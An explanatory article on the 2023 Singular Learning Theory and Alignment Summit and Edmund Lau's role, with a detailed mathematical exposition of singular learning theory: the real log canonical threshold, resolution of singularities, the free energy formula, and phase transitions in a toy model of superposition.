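# Edmund Lau's talks at the 2023 Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit

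## The 2023 summit and Edmund Lau's part in it

The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit was a two-week meeting in June and July 2023, held partly online and partly in Berkeley, California. It was meant to teach singular learning theory (SLT) to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. SLT is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, developed over about twenty years. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves in models, including neural networks, where many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Edmund Lau, then a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, was one of the teachers. Two months later he was first author of a paper on estimating one of the theory's central quantities for a trained network.

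### The two weeks

The summit opened on June 19. Published announcements give different closing dates, July 1 in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) and July 2 in another.

The first week, which the organisers called the Primer, consisted of online introductory lectures for anyone with the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in computer science, mathematics or physics. The organisers planned to cover thermodynamics, catastrophe theory (the mathematics of sudden jumps in smoothly varying systems), algebraic geometry and SLT itself. They also planned sessions on experiments, alignment and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computation a trained network carries out). In the second week, participants met at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley for research talks and discussion. The plan for that week included the mathematics behind a well-known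 paper on toy models of superposition, and a weekend hackathon for building tools based on the theory.

The lectures came to more than 20 hours of recordings, according to Carroll (2023) in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, and were posted on YouTube. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI-risk podcast AXRP, took a week off to attend. In AXRP's *31* (2024), an interview with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, Filan said he was the person on the recordings who asks "kind of basic questions". The organisers of a follow-up conference in Oxford that November suggested watching several of the lectures as preparation, in *apply now for the 2023 developmental interpretability* (2023).

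### Who organised it

Timaeus, a research organisation that applies SLT to AI safety, now lists the summit among its past events, but it had not publicly launched when the summit took place. Its launch post, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), is dated October 22, 2023. The post nevertheless lists the Berkeley conference under the events that "we're organizing", and Timaeus' *Latest News* has entries for the Primer and the Berkeley conference four months before its entry for the launch.

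Most of this comes from the founders themselves, but an attendee remembers it the same way. In AXRP's *38.2* (2024), Filan told Jesse Hoogland that "you ran" the summer school, and Hoogland replied by listing the workshop among the group's outreach events. It seems safe to conclude that people who later founded Timaeus organised the summit before the organisation had a name, though it is less clear how they divided the work.

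The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley, streamed the Primer, and Shaowei Lin announced the summit on the institute's blog. Lin, who also spoke at the summit, had written a doctoral thesis on the algebra behind SLT in 2011, when few people outside Japan worked on the subject.

Much of the expertise came from Melbourne. Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, had turned to Watanabe's work after AlphaGo and early results on scaling made him suspect that deep learning had real scientific content. He told AXRP that when he first opened Watanabe's 2009 book, he decided that its claim about geometry and statistics could not be true and put it away for a while. He then formed a small group of students, the Melbourne Deep Learning Group, which held a weekly online seminar. In 2022 members of the group published an introduction to SLT for deep learning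 researchers, with Susan Wei as first author. Murfet and Wei were both on the summit's advance list of speakers. Liam Carroll, whose master's thesis Murfet had supervised, wrote five posts to accompany the Primer. They came out between June 15 and June 24, so anyone following the lectures could read along.

### The lectures, and which of them were Lau's

The surviving titles fall into series. Timaeus's reading list, *Learn about SLT*, recommends "SLT High 1: The Logic of Phase Transitions" for how to reason about learning with the theory's main formula, and "SLT High 3: The Learning Coefficient" for intuition about the theory's measure of complexity. The "SLT Low" lectures seem to have gone further into the derivations. Leon Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, wrote up one slide of "SLT Low 4", in which the speaker replaces a difficult integral with a more tractable one so that algebraic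 geometry can be applied. "High" and "Low" therefore probably refer to the level of abstraction. There was also a physics series. An index of online videos, *singular learning theory*, lists the 80-minute "Singularities and nonlinear dynamics (Physics 3)", along with a short talk called "The Plan" and a half-hour keynote by Watanabe.

Two other speakers kept records of their own talks. Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a talk on phase transitions, with toy loss landscapes and results from the master's thesis. Lin outlined two projects in *All you need is relative information*, one on learning from time series and the other on generalising the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

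No such record has been found for Lau. The advance publicity named five speakers (Murfet, Wei, Lin, Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel) and listed the rest as "others". The known titles of the High, Low and physics lectures don't include speakers' names, so crediting him with a particular lecture, slide or remark would be guesswork. The content of the teaching is easier to establish, because Lau wrote notes on the same theory, viewers such as Lang reported what they saw, and Carroll's posts cover much of the same material as the Primer.

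Lau's standing in the field in June 2023 is also fairly clear from Carroll's list of introductory blogs on SLT that month, which had two authors, Hoogland and Lau. Lau's blog was called *Probably Singular*. The paper on the local learning coefficient followed in August, and its conference version, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), has Murfet and Wei among its co-authors. In November 2023 Carroll and Lau wrote a post explaining a study of phase transitions in a small network. A 2024 paper by Zach Furman and Lau checked how accurate estimates of the coefficient are at larger scale. More recently, according to *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, Lau joined Hoogland, Murfet and others on a paper connecting SLT with minimum description length, the principle of preferring whichever model compresses the data best.

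### Models, priors and K(w)

A parametrised model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting of the parameters w. In a neural network w is the full list of weights, perhaps billions of numbers, and x is a data point. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters that expresses what it assumes before seeing any data. After n data points x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

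p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) = φ(w) · p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) / Zₙ

Here Zₙ is the integral of the numerator over all parameters, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. It is also the probability the whole model assigns to the data.

The loss of a parameter w is the average negative log-probability of the data under w, Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w), so the numerator becomes φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)). A parameter's weight therefore falls exponentially as its loss increases, and it falls faster when n is larger.

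Suppose the data come from some true distribution q(x). The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model with parameter w is

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ] dx

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model with parameter w matches the truth. As the amount of data grows, the loss converges to K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w. Where the posterior concentrates therefore depends largely on the geometry of K near its lowest points.

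### Regular and singular models

Lang quotes Carroll's definition of a regular model, which has two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite at every parameter. This matrix measures how sharply the model's distribution responds to small changes in the parameter w. It is degenerate at any point where moving in some direction produces no first-order change in the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular.

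Linear regression with independent inputs is regular. Its K is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, around that point.

A network with one hidden unit is already different. Let it compute f(x) = a·tanh(bx), and let the observed output be f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance one. If the truth is noise alone, then

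K(a, b) = ½ · E[ a² tanh²(bx) ]

where E averages over the inputs. This is zero whenever a = 0, because the unit's output then counts for nothing. It is also zero whenever b = 0, because the unit then ignores its input. So in place of a single best parameter there are two whole lines of them, which cross at the origin.

In a regression model like this one, the Fisher matrix is degenerate exactly when the derivatives of f with respect to the parameters are linearly dependent. The derivative is tanh(bx) for a, and a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)) for b. The first is zero on the line b = 0, the second is zero on the line a = 0, and both are zero at the origin. Away from the origin, K curves upward across either line and is flat along it. Close to the origin, K behaves like a constant times a²b², so even its second derivatives are zero at the origin, and no quadratic bowl approximates it. The Gaussian approximation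 needs curvature in every direction, so it fails at every point on the two lines.

If the true function were a tanh unit with nonzero weights, such as 2·tanh(3x), the problem would be much milder. Only two parameters, (2, 3) and (−2, −3), would fit it perfectly, and each would be a separate, bowl-shaped minimum of the loss. The model is singular in both cases, but how much this matters to a learner depends on the function it is trying to fit.

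For an algebraic geometer, the crossed lines have one singularity, the point where they cross. SLT writers often call every point on the lines a singularity, because the gradient of K is zero at all of them. Lang raised this confusion with Carroll, using the same pair of crossed axes. Carroll replied with a different distinction, calling the case regular if K looks like a full-rank quadratic near each of its zeros and strictly singular otherwise.

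Larger networks have many more redundancies of this kind. With the ReLU activation, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In a regular model with d parameters, every setting of the parameters has the same complexity, d/2. In a singular model, the complexity can vary between settings. SLT measures it with the real log canonical threshold, which can be well below d/2.

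This sets SLT apart from the standard large-sample results for regular statistical models, but SLT's advocates sometimes present it as a victory over classical theory in general, which they say just counts parameters. One commenter on Carroll's introduction called that a bit of a strawman, correctly objecting that VC theory, a pillar of classical learning theory, already depends on how many distinct behaviours a model class can produce and not directly on its number of parameters. The same commenter granted that VC theory does not explain why neural networks generalise either.

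### Why the organisers thought this mattered for alignment

Lin argued in the announcement that it would help to understand what knowledge and computation an AI system contains and how training puts them there. SLT is a theory of what happens during learning, so it might contribute to that understanding, which might let people steer the result. Lin added that this "will not solve AI alignment on its own".

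More specifically, the organisers hoped that SLT could explain when and why phase transitions happen. These are abrupt changes in what a learner has settled on. Interpretability researchers had already seen some abilities of language models appear suddenly in training, together with recognisable internal structures. An explanation might yield tools for detecting such changes in large networks. About ten days after the summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) marked its end with *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which turned the idea into a research agenda.

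When Gietelink Oldenziel first asked Murfet what SLT could say about alignment, Murfet thought the answer was nothing. He told AXRP that he changed his mind by taking AI progress seriously while reading more about the alignment problem. By 2024 he had a fuller argument, which builds on an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Developers align models mostly by adjusting the training data. But some patterns are deeper than others, meaning that they explain more of the data, and training may fix those more firmly in the network. If reasoning and planning are deep patterns and good conduct is a shallower one, good conduct may be the first to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Murfet said SLT might help to establish whether training works this way, but he did not claim that it had solved the problem.

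In June 2023 there was an obvious gap between SLT and deep learning practice. SLT's theorems are about Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows a single path through parameter space. Carroll warned readers that the core theorems were rigorously proven but that their bearing on modern deep learning, and on alignment, was "still speculative". A year later, Murfet told AXRP that much the same had been true at the time of the summit, though he thought the evidence had since improved.

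Another commenter on Carroll's post doubted that the machinery was necessary. Computers store weights with finite precision, the commenter argued, so one could count how many settings of the bits produce each function. A training process with some randomness will tend to land on low-loss functions that many settings produce, which already gives a preference for simplicity without algebraic geometry. The commenter asked what SLT adds. A reasonable answer is that the counting argument does not supply the counts. For continuous parameters, the count becomes the volume of parameters whose error stays below a small tolerance, and SLT has a way to calculate how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

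## The real log canonical threshold

### Volume near the best parameters

The volume in question is the prior probability of all the parameters whose error falls below a tolerance t:

V(t) = ∫ φ(w) dw, over the parameters with K(w) < t

Suppose that the parameter space is bounded and that K is analytic, meaning that around every parameter it equals a convergent power series. Then, leaving aside the trivial case where K is zero everywhere, V(t) can shrink in only one kind of way as t goes to zero:

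V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters. The exponent λ is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is its multiplicity. If no parameter matches the truth exactly, one first subtracts the smallest value of K from K.

When λ is small, the volume V(t) of parameters with error below t shrinks slowly as t decreases. When m = 1, halving a small t multiplies this volume by about 2^(−λ). Lau and colleagues express this in bits. It takes −log₂ V(t) bits to single out these parameters, so λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

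In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1. Lau's notes, *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, prove this in two ways. One proof uses the Morse lemma, which says that around a minimum with curvature in every direction, a smooth change of coordinates turns K into exactly x₁² + … + x_d². The parameters with K below t then fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √t, whose volume is a constant times t^(d/2). The change of coordinates stretches volumes and the prior weights them, but close to the minimum both effects change only the constant. Each halving of the error takes another half a bit per parameter, because the error grows with the square of the distance from the minimum.

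The other proof integrates exp(−nK(w)) against the prior. Near the minimum this is a Gaussian integral that shrinks like n^(−d/2). It is less obvious why an integral over all parameters has the same exponent as a volume.

### The density of states and its two transforms

Lau's notes list six equivalent definitions of λ and m, which use the zeta function, a Laplace integral, the free energy, the density of states, the volume and the resolution of singularities. The notes contain a few slips, such as putting the zeta function's pole at λ instead of −λ and leaving out the minus sign in front of the free energy's logarithm. They also don't explain why the definitions agree, but an argument that a viewer reported from the "SLT Low 4" lecture explains much of this.

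The argument starts from the density of states, the derivative of the volume:

v(t) = V′(t) = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw

Here δ is the Dirac delta, an idealised spike that picks out the parameters with error exactly t. Differentiating the volume law shows that v(t) is approximately a constant times t^(λ−1) · (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t.

The Laplace transform multiplies v(t) by e^(−nt) and integrates over t. Swapping the order of integration gives

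∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

The right-hand side is the averaged evidence. To get it from the evidence Zₙ, one divides by the probability that the true distribution assigns to the data, then replaces the random quantity in the exponent with its expected value, nK(w). The name is slightly misleading, because the averaging happens inside the exponent. Averaging the divided evidence itself over data sets would give 1 for every n.

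The factor e^(−nt) is close to one when t is far below 1/n and close to zero when t is far above it, so the averaged evidence is roughly V(1/n). More precisely, it behaves like a constant times n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant, which gives the complexity terms of the free energy formula.

The Mellin transform multiplies v(t) by a power of t instead, and the result is the zeta function:

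ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

Here z is a complex number. The integral converges when z has a positive real part, but it diverges once z is so negative that K(w)^z grows too fast near the zeros of K. Suppose v(t) were exactly t^(λ−1) · (log 1/t)^(m−1) for t between 0 and 1, and zero beyond. The integral would then be

ζ(z) = (m−1)! / (z + λ)^m

This formula is defined for every z except −λ, where it has a pole of order m. The zeta function of an actual model has further terms, but they add only lower-order poles at −λ and poles further to the left. Its largest pole is therefore −λ, with order m. λ is called a threshold because the integral of K(w)^(−s) is finite for s < λ and infinite for s ≥ λ.

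The Mellin transform has an inverse, so the poles of the zeta function can be used to recover how v(t) behaves near zero, and from that how the evidence behaves for large n. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives exact formulas that link the coefficients at each stage. Lin raises K to the power −z, so the poles there are positive and λ is the smallest of them. Using the zeta function helps because a good change of variables can break it into easy one-variable integrals.

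### Resolution of singularities

That happens when K is a monomial, a product of powers of the coordinates such as u₁²u₂⁴. Most functions are not monomials, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem that makes it possible to treat them as if they were. For any analytic K that is never negative, there is a map w = g(u), from a space that finitely many coordinate patches cover, such that in each patch

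K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) · |g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|

The exponents are non-negative whole numbers and b(u) is positive. The factor |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much g stretches or squeezes volume. The map is one-to-one away from the zeros of K, so rewriting the zeta function in terms of u doesn't change its value.

In these coordinates the poles come from integrals of the form

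∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1)

Each such factor has a pole at z = −(h+1)/(2k). The largest pole corresponds to the smallest of these ratios, so

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

where the minimum runs over every coordinate in every patch, skipping coordinates with k_j = 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that reach the minimum together. A larger k makes K flatter near u = 0 and lowers λ. A larger h means that g squeezes more volume out of that region, which raises λ. Since λ is a ratio of whole numbers, it has to be rational, which is far from obvious from the definition by volume.

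The basic step in building g is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. For K = w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²), and the Jacobian determinant has absolute value |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it does not affect the poles. The first coordinate therefore has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives λ = (1+1)/2 = 1, the expected value for a regular model with two parameters. A second patch, with w₁ and w₂ swapped, covers the one direction the first patch misses and gives the same λ.

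Different sequences of blow-ups can resolve K. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) points out that there are infinitely many resolutions and that all of them give the same λ and m.

Lau's notes also contain an unfinished seventh definition. It concerns ideals, which are sets of functions closed under addition and under multiplication by other functions, and he remarked that it involved "various square roots" he didn't understand. The trouble may come from Lin's convention for the threshold of an ideal. When K is comparable to a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r², Lin raises that sum to the power −z/2, so the ideal generated by the f's has threshold 2λ.

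### An example with two parameters

Let w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1, with a uniform prior, and let K = w₁²w₂². This K is already a monomial. The prior density is 1/4, and by symmetry the zeta function is the square of a one-variable integral:

ζ(z) = (∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw)² = 1/(2z+1)²

It has a single pole, at z = −1/2, of order two. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. One can check this against the volume directly. The condition K < t says that |w₁w₂| is below √t, and the area of that region, as a fraction of the square, is

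V(t) = √t · (1 + ½ log 1/t)

For K = w₁² + w₂² on the same square, the parameters with K below t form a disc of area πt, so V(t) = πt/4 and λ = 1. Both models have two parameters, but at t = 0.0001 V(t) is about 0.056 for the singular model and 0.000079 for this one, a ratio of about 700. At t = 0.000001 the ratio is about 10,000.

The exact fits for K = w₁²w₂² form two crossing lines, like those of the small tanh network. Away from the crossing, only one squared coordinate matters, which already gives λ = 1/2. The crossing doesn't lower λ further, but two coordinates reach the minimum together there. This produces the logarithm, which raises the volume at t = 0.0001 from the order of 0.01 to 0.056.

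*Singular Learning Theory Part II* (Lin, 2013) gives a statistical model that behaves this way. Someone tosses a fair coin with probability 1 − y, and otherwise tosses a coin that lands heads with probability (1+x)/2. The overall chance of heads is (1+xy)/2, so the data carry information only about the product xy. If the truth is a fair coin, K = −½ log(1 − x²y²), which is close to ½x²y² when xy is small. With x and y uniform between 0 and 1, the averaged evidence after N tosses is approximately √(π/8) · N^(−1/2) · log N, while a regular two-parameter model would give a constant times N^(−1).

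The tanh network has the same λ and m when it learns from pure noise. Over any bounded range of weights, its K lies between two constant multiples of a²b², and constant factors don't change λ or m.

Two rules cover many other cases. When K is a sum of functions of separate parameters, its λ is the sum of their λ's, and its multiplicity m is the sum of their multiplicities minus the number of plus signs. When K is a product of such functions, its λ is the smallest of their λ's, and its m is the sum of the multiplicities of the functions with that λ. A single squared parameter has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the sum w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the product w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

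### Parameter count, Hessian rank and flatness

If the prior is positive at the exact fits, λ is at most d/2. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, adds that λ is strictly smaller than d/2 if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is degenerate at one of these fits. But Jeffreys' prior, a traditional choice that is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, is zero at the singularities, which raises λ to at least d/2.

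Below that ceiling, the parameter count gives little information about λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) studied networks that square their inputs at each activation and reuse a single two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. When the true parameter had all weights zero, λ there was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two and 3/124 for five. The deeper networks were therefore simpler in this sense, even though they had the same number of parameters.

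λ also depends on the truth. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers a network that computes b·a^r·x^r, where r is at least 2. For a true function other than zero, λ = 1/2, because the data determine the product b·a^r and nothing else. If the true function is zero, λ falls to 1/(2r).

The rank of the Hessian counts the directions in which K has a positive second derivative. It works as a guide when the remaining parameters are completely free, but it can fail otherwise. If K = w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the rank is 1 and λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, with w uniform between −1 and 1, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the rank is zero. Carroll objects in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* that a model with no effective dimensions should have a K that is zero everywhere, and this one does not. The volume,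 V(t) = t^(1/4), gives a sensible answer of λ = 1/4. Carroll interprets λ as half the number of effective dimensions, so this model has half an effective dimension.

The table shows how loosely the rank at the origin constrains λ when there are two parameters.

| K | Rank of the Hessian at the origin | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
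| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (w₂² − w₁³)² | 0 | 5/12 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The entry 5/12 belongs to a curve with a cusp, a sharp point at the origin. Parameters with |w₁| below s² and |w₂| below s³ have K of order s¹² or less, and they fill an area proportional to s⁵. So the region near the cusp where K is at most t has a volume of at least a constant times t^(5/12), and a full resolution confirms the exponent. Here the singular point lowers λ, since the rest of the curve has λ = 1/2.

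The rank does limit λ, which lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4 at an exact fit where the Hessian has rank r. Around such a point, one can choose coordinates in which K is a sum of r squares plus a function of the other d − r coordinates that has no second-order terms. That function has no third-order terms either, because K would otherwise be negative somewhere, so it grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the other function contributes between zero and (d − r)/4.

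Graziani applies the upper limit to polynomial networks, with d reduced to allow for the network's symmetries, and concludes that some singular points in the set of functions a network can compute leave λ unchanged. Where two sheets of functions pass through each other, the network can look ordinary near each of the parameters involved, and λ drops only if the rank drops at one of them.

Flatness, in the usual sense of low curvature, is also different from λ. If K = cw², then V(t) = √(t/c) for small t. Making c a hundred times smaller makes the volume ten times larger at every small tolerance, but λ remains 1/2. Some earlier work measured flatness by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Lau and colleagues object that this is ill-defined for neural networks, because the determinant is zero at degenerate minima. Rescaling the weights without changing the function can also change Hessian-based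 measures. It leaves λ unchanged, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants.

Still, λ describes the limit as the tolerance t goes to zero, and curvature can matter more at tolerances that are relevant in practice. For example, K = w⁴ has a smaller λ than the very shallow bowl K = 0.0001w², but the bowl contains more volume until t drops below 10⁻⁸. Since n data points correspond roughly to a tolerance of 1/n, a learner would need about a hundred million of them before the smaller λ gave the quartic more volume. This example is artificial and doesn't show that real networks behave this way.

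### Calculating λ

Hironaka's theorem comes with a procedure for finding a resolution, but it is usually infeasible for a realistic model. Mathematicians have instead worked out λ for one family of models at a time. Watanabe's 2024 list includes some neural networks, deep linear networks, several kinds of mixture model, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models. According to *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026), it is still unknown how λ depends in general on the size of the learning machine.

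Upper bounds are easier to get because one can ignore part of the parameter space. Leaving out a region can only reduce the volume, so the exponent for what remains is at least the true λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) uses this approach, considering only a region where a convenient change of coordinates is invertible.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues published what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly at a given point for every polynomial in two variables. It plots the exponents of the polynomial's terms as points in the plane and reads λ off the boundary of the region they span, after shifting one variable where necessary. Earlier versions could keep shifting forever, but the new one has a proven limit on the number of steps. They also used their exact values to check the usual method of estimating λ by random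 sampling. For the networks with squaring activations, the estimates were too low by about 10 percent with one layer and 75 percent with five. But they tried only one sampler setting, and such estimates are sensitive to the settings.

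## The free energy formula and phase transitions

### The formula and its conditions

The free energy Fₙ is −log Zₙ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole model assigns to the data. Watanabe's formula describes how it grows with the number of data points n:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

Here w₀ is an optimal parameter, λ is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) and m is its multiplicity. The first term is the total loss of the best parameter, and it grows in proportion to n. The second term increases the free energy because the prior is spread over many parameters that turn out to be worse. The third term lowers the free energy slightly when m is greater than one, since log log n is only 2.6 even with a million data points. Oₚ(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded, with high probability, as n grows. It includes the effect of the prior's density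 near the best parameters.

The averaged evidence already has the terms in λ and m, so what remains is to show that the randomness of real data doesn't spoil them. Watanabe writes the sample version of K as

nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · Aₙ(w)

where Aₙ has mean zero. The parameters that contribute most to the evidence have nK(w) of order one. The random part is then of order one as well, provided that Aₙ behaves, and it affects only the remainder. The difficulty is that Aₙ takes the form 0/0 at the exact fits. In the coordinates that Hironaka's theorem supplies, the division can be carried out, and Aₙ converges to a well-defined Gaussian process. The theorem therefore does more here than help calculate λ.

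The proof assumes independent data from a fixed distribution, a compact parameter set and an analytic loss. It also assumes all optimal parameters give the same distribution, which can fail if the model cannot represent the true distribution. If it fails, a larger extra term may appear in the formula.

The formula also applies to prediction, because the expected loss on the next data point equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1. The λ log n term grows by about λ/n over that step, so a Bayesian learner whose model contains the truth has an expected excess loss of about λ/n.

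### The Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in these units is nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the parameter that fits the data best and d is the number of parameters. BIC agrees with the free energy formula to leading order for a regular model, where λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a singular model, the (d/2) log n term is usually too large.

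In the earlier example K = w₁²w₂², λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At n = 1,000, BIC adds a penalty of 6.9, while the terms in λ and m come to 1.5. Ignoring constants, BIC understates the model's evidence by a factor of more than 200.

Replacing d/2 with λ creates a practical problem because λ depends on the unknown true distribution. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe avoided this by averaging the total loss over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. This average has the same leading terms as the free energy, and computing it doesn't require knowing λ. In a numerical comparison in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), it came closer than BIC to the asymptotic free energy when the model had more parameters than it needed.

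### Comparing regions of one model

BIC is for choosing between models, but the same reasoning applies within a single model. The evidence is an integral, so one can cut the parameter space into regions and add up their contributions. Let Zₙ(A) be the contribution of region A and Fₙ(A) its negative logarithm. The posterior probability of A is Zₙ(A)/Zₙ, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. If w_A is the best parameter in the region, and the formula's conditions hold there, then

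Fₙ(A) ≈ nLₙ(w_A) + λ_A log n + c_A

The term c_A collects the region's prior weight and the other small terms. SLT writers call such regions phases, rather loosely.

Suppose that phase A has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 2, while phase B has no excess loss and λ = 10. Subtracting the loss that both share and ignoring the constants gives these free energies:

| n | Phase A: 0.01n + 2 log n | Phase B: 10 log n |
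|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 69.1 |
| 7,100 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| 20,000 | 219.8 | 99.0 |

With little data, the simpler phase, A, has almost all the posterior probability, although it fits worse. Its worse fit adds 0.01n to its free energy, while B's extra complexity adds only 8 log n to B's, so B eventually has the lower free energy. The two are equal when n/log n = 8/0.01 = 800, which is near n = 7,100. Because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy, the change is fairly abrupt. The odds are about 80 to 1 in favour of A at n = 6,600 and about 90 to 1 against it at n = 7,600.

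This crossing point is only approximate. If c_B were larger than c_A by 5, the crossing would move to about n = 7,660. The losses also vary from one data set to another. If B matches the true distribution, the difference in total loss at n = 7,100 has a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.01 × 7,100), or 12, and a fluctuation of that size can shift the crossing by more than a thousand data points either way.

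A Bayesian transition can also happen without new data. At n = 5,000 the posterior still favors phase A, but it would move to B if the true distribution changed so that A's excess loss rose above about 0.0136. Changing the prior can have a similar effect. In a transition during training, by contrast, a single network's weights move from one region to another while the data set stays the same. The derivation above does not include training steps.

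### The toy model of superposition

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. The summit's second week was to cover the mathematics of a small network that does this. In October 2023, Chen, Lau and colleagues published a paper on that network, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which examined whether Bayesian transitions occur at moderate n and whether gradient descent shows anything similar.

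Chen and colleagues studied a network that compresses six numbers into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and only one of the six numbers in each input is nonzero. Each of the six columns of W has two entries and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, so with the six biases the network has 18 parameters. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and catalogued 18 families of critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. At these points, the tips of the main arrows form a square, a regular pentagon or a regular hexagon.

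The hexagon represents all six inputs. Rotating it is the only continuous change that keeps the loss constant, so 17 directions affect the loss and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon does not represent one input, so that input's arrow and bias can vary within limits without changing the loss. This frees three more parameters and gives λ = 7. The pentagon has a lower λ but a higher loss (0.06874, compared with 0.04819 for the hexagon), so the theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon as data accumulate.

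With constants estimated from the prior, the free energies of the pentagon and hexagon cross at n = 601. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at a range of n, using ten data sets for each, and sorted them by the number of corners and of positive biases. The samples shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and 700. This is good evidence that an asymptotic formula can work at modest n, although the match depends on the constants as well as λ. Without the constants, the predicted crossing would be near 445. The paper's printed likelihood contains a factor of ½ that its tabulated losses leave out. Including it would put the crossing near 1,300, so the sampler presumably used the likelihood without it. The sorting became unreliable below about n = 400, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison there.

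They also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 data points, starting near a square so that it would pass through high-loss configurations. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the plateaus matched the catalogued critical points. About a quarter of the 30 runs had such a transition. Whenever the loss fell, the estimated λ rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Some very degenerate squares had negative estimates, which are impossible for the true λ, but the order of the estimates still seemed right.

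This led to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training moves a network from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same transition at some amount of data n. A drop in loss accompanied by a drop in λ would count against it. No observed transition showed this pattern, but the analysis was inconclusive for two transitions among the squares because the predicted n was so small that the neglected terms could determine the outcome.

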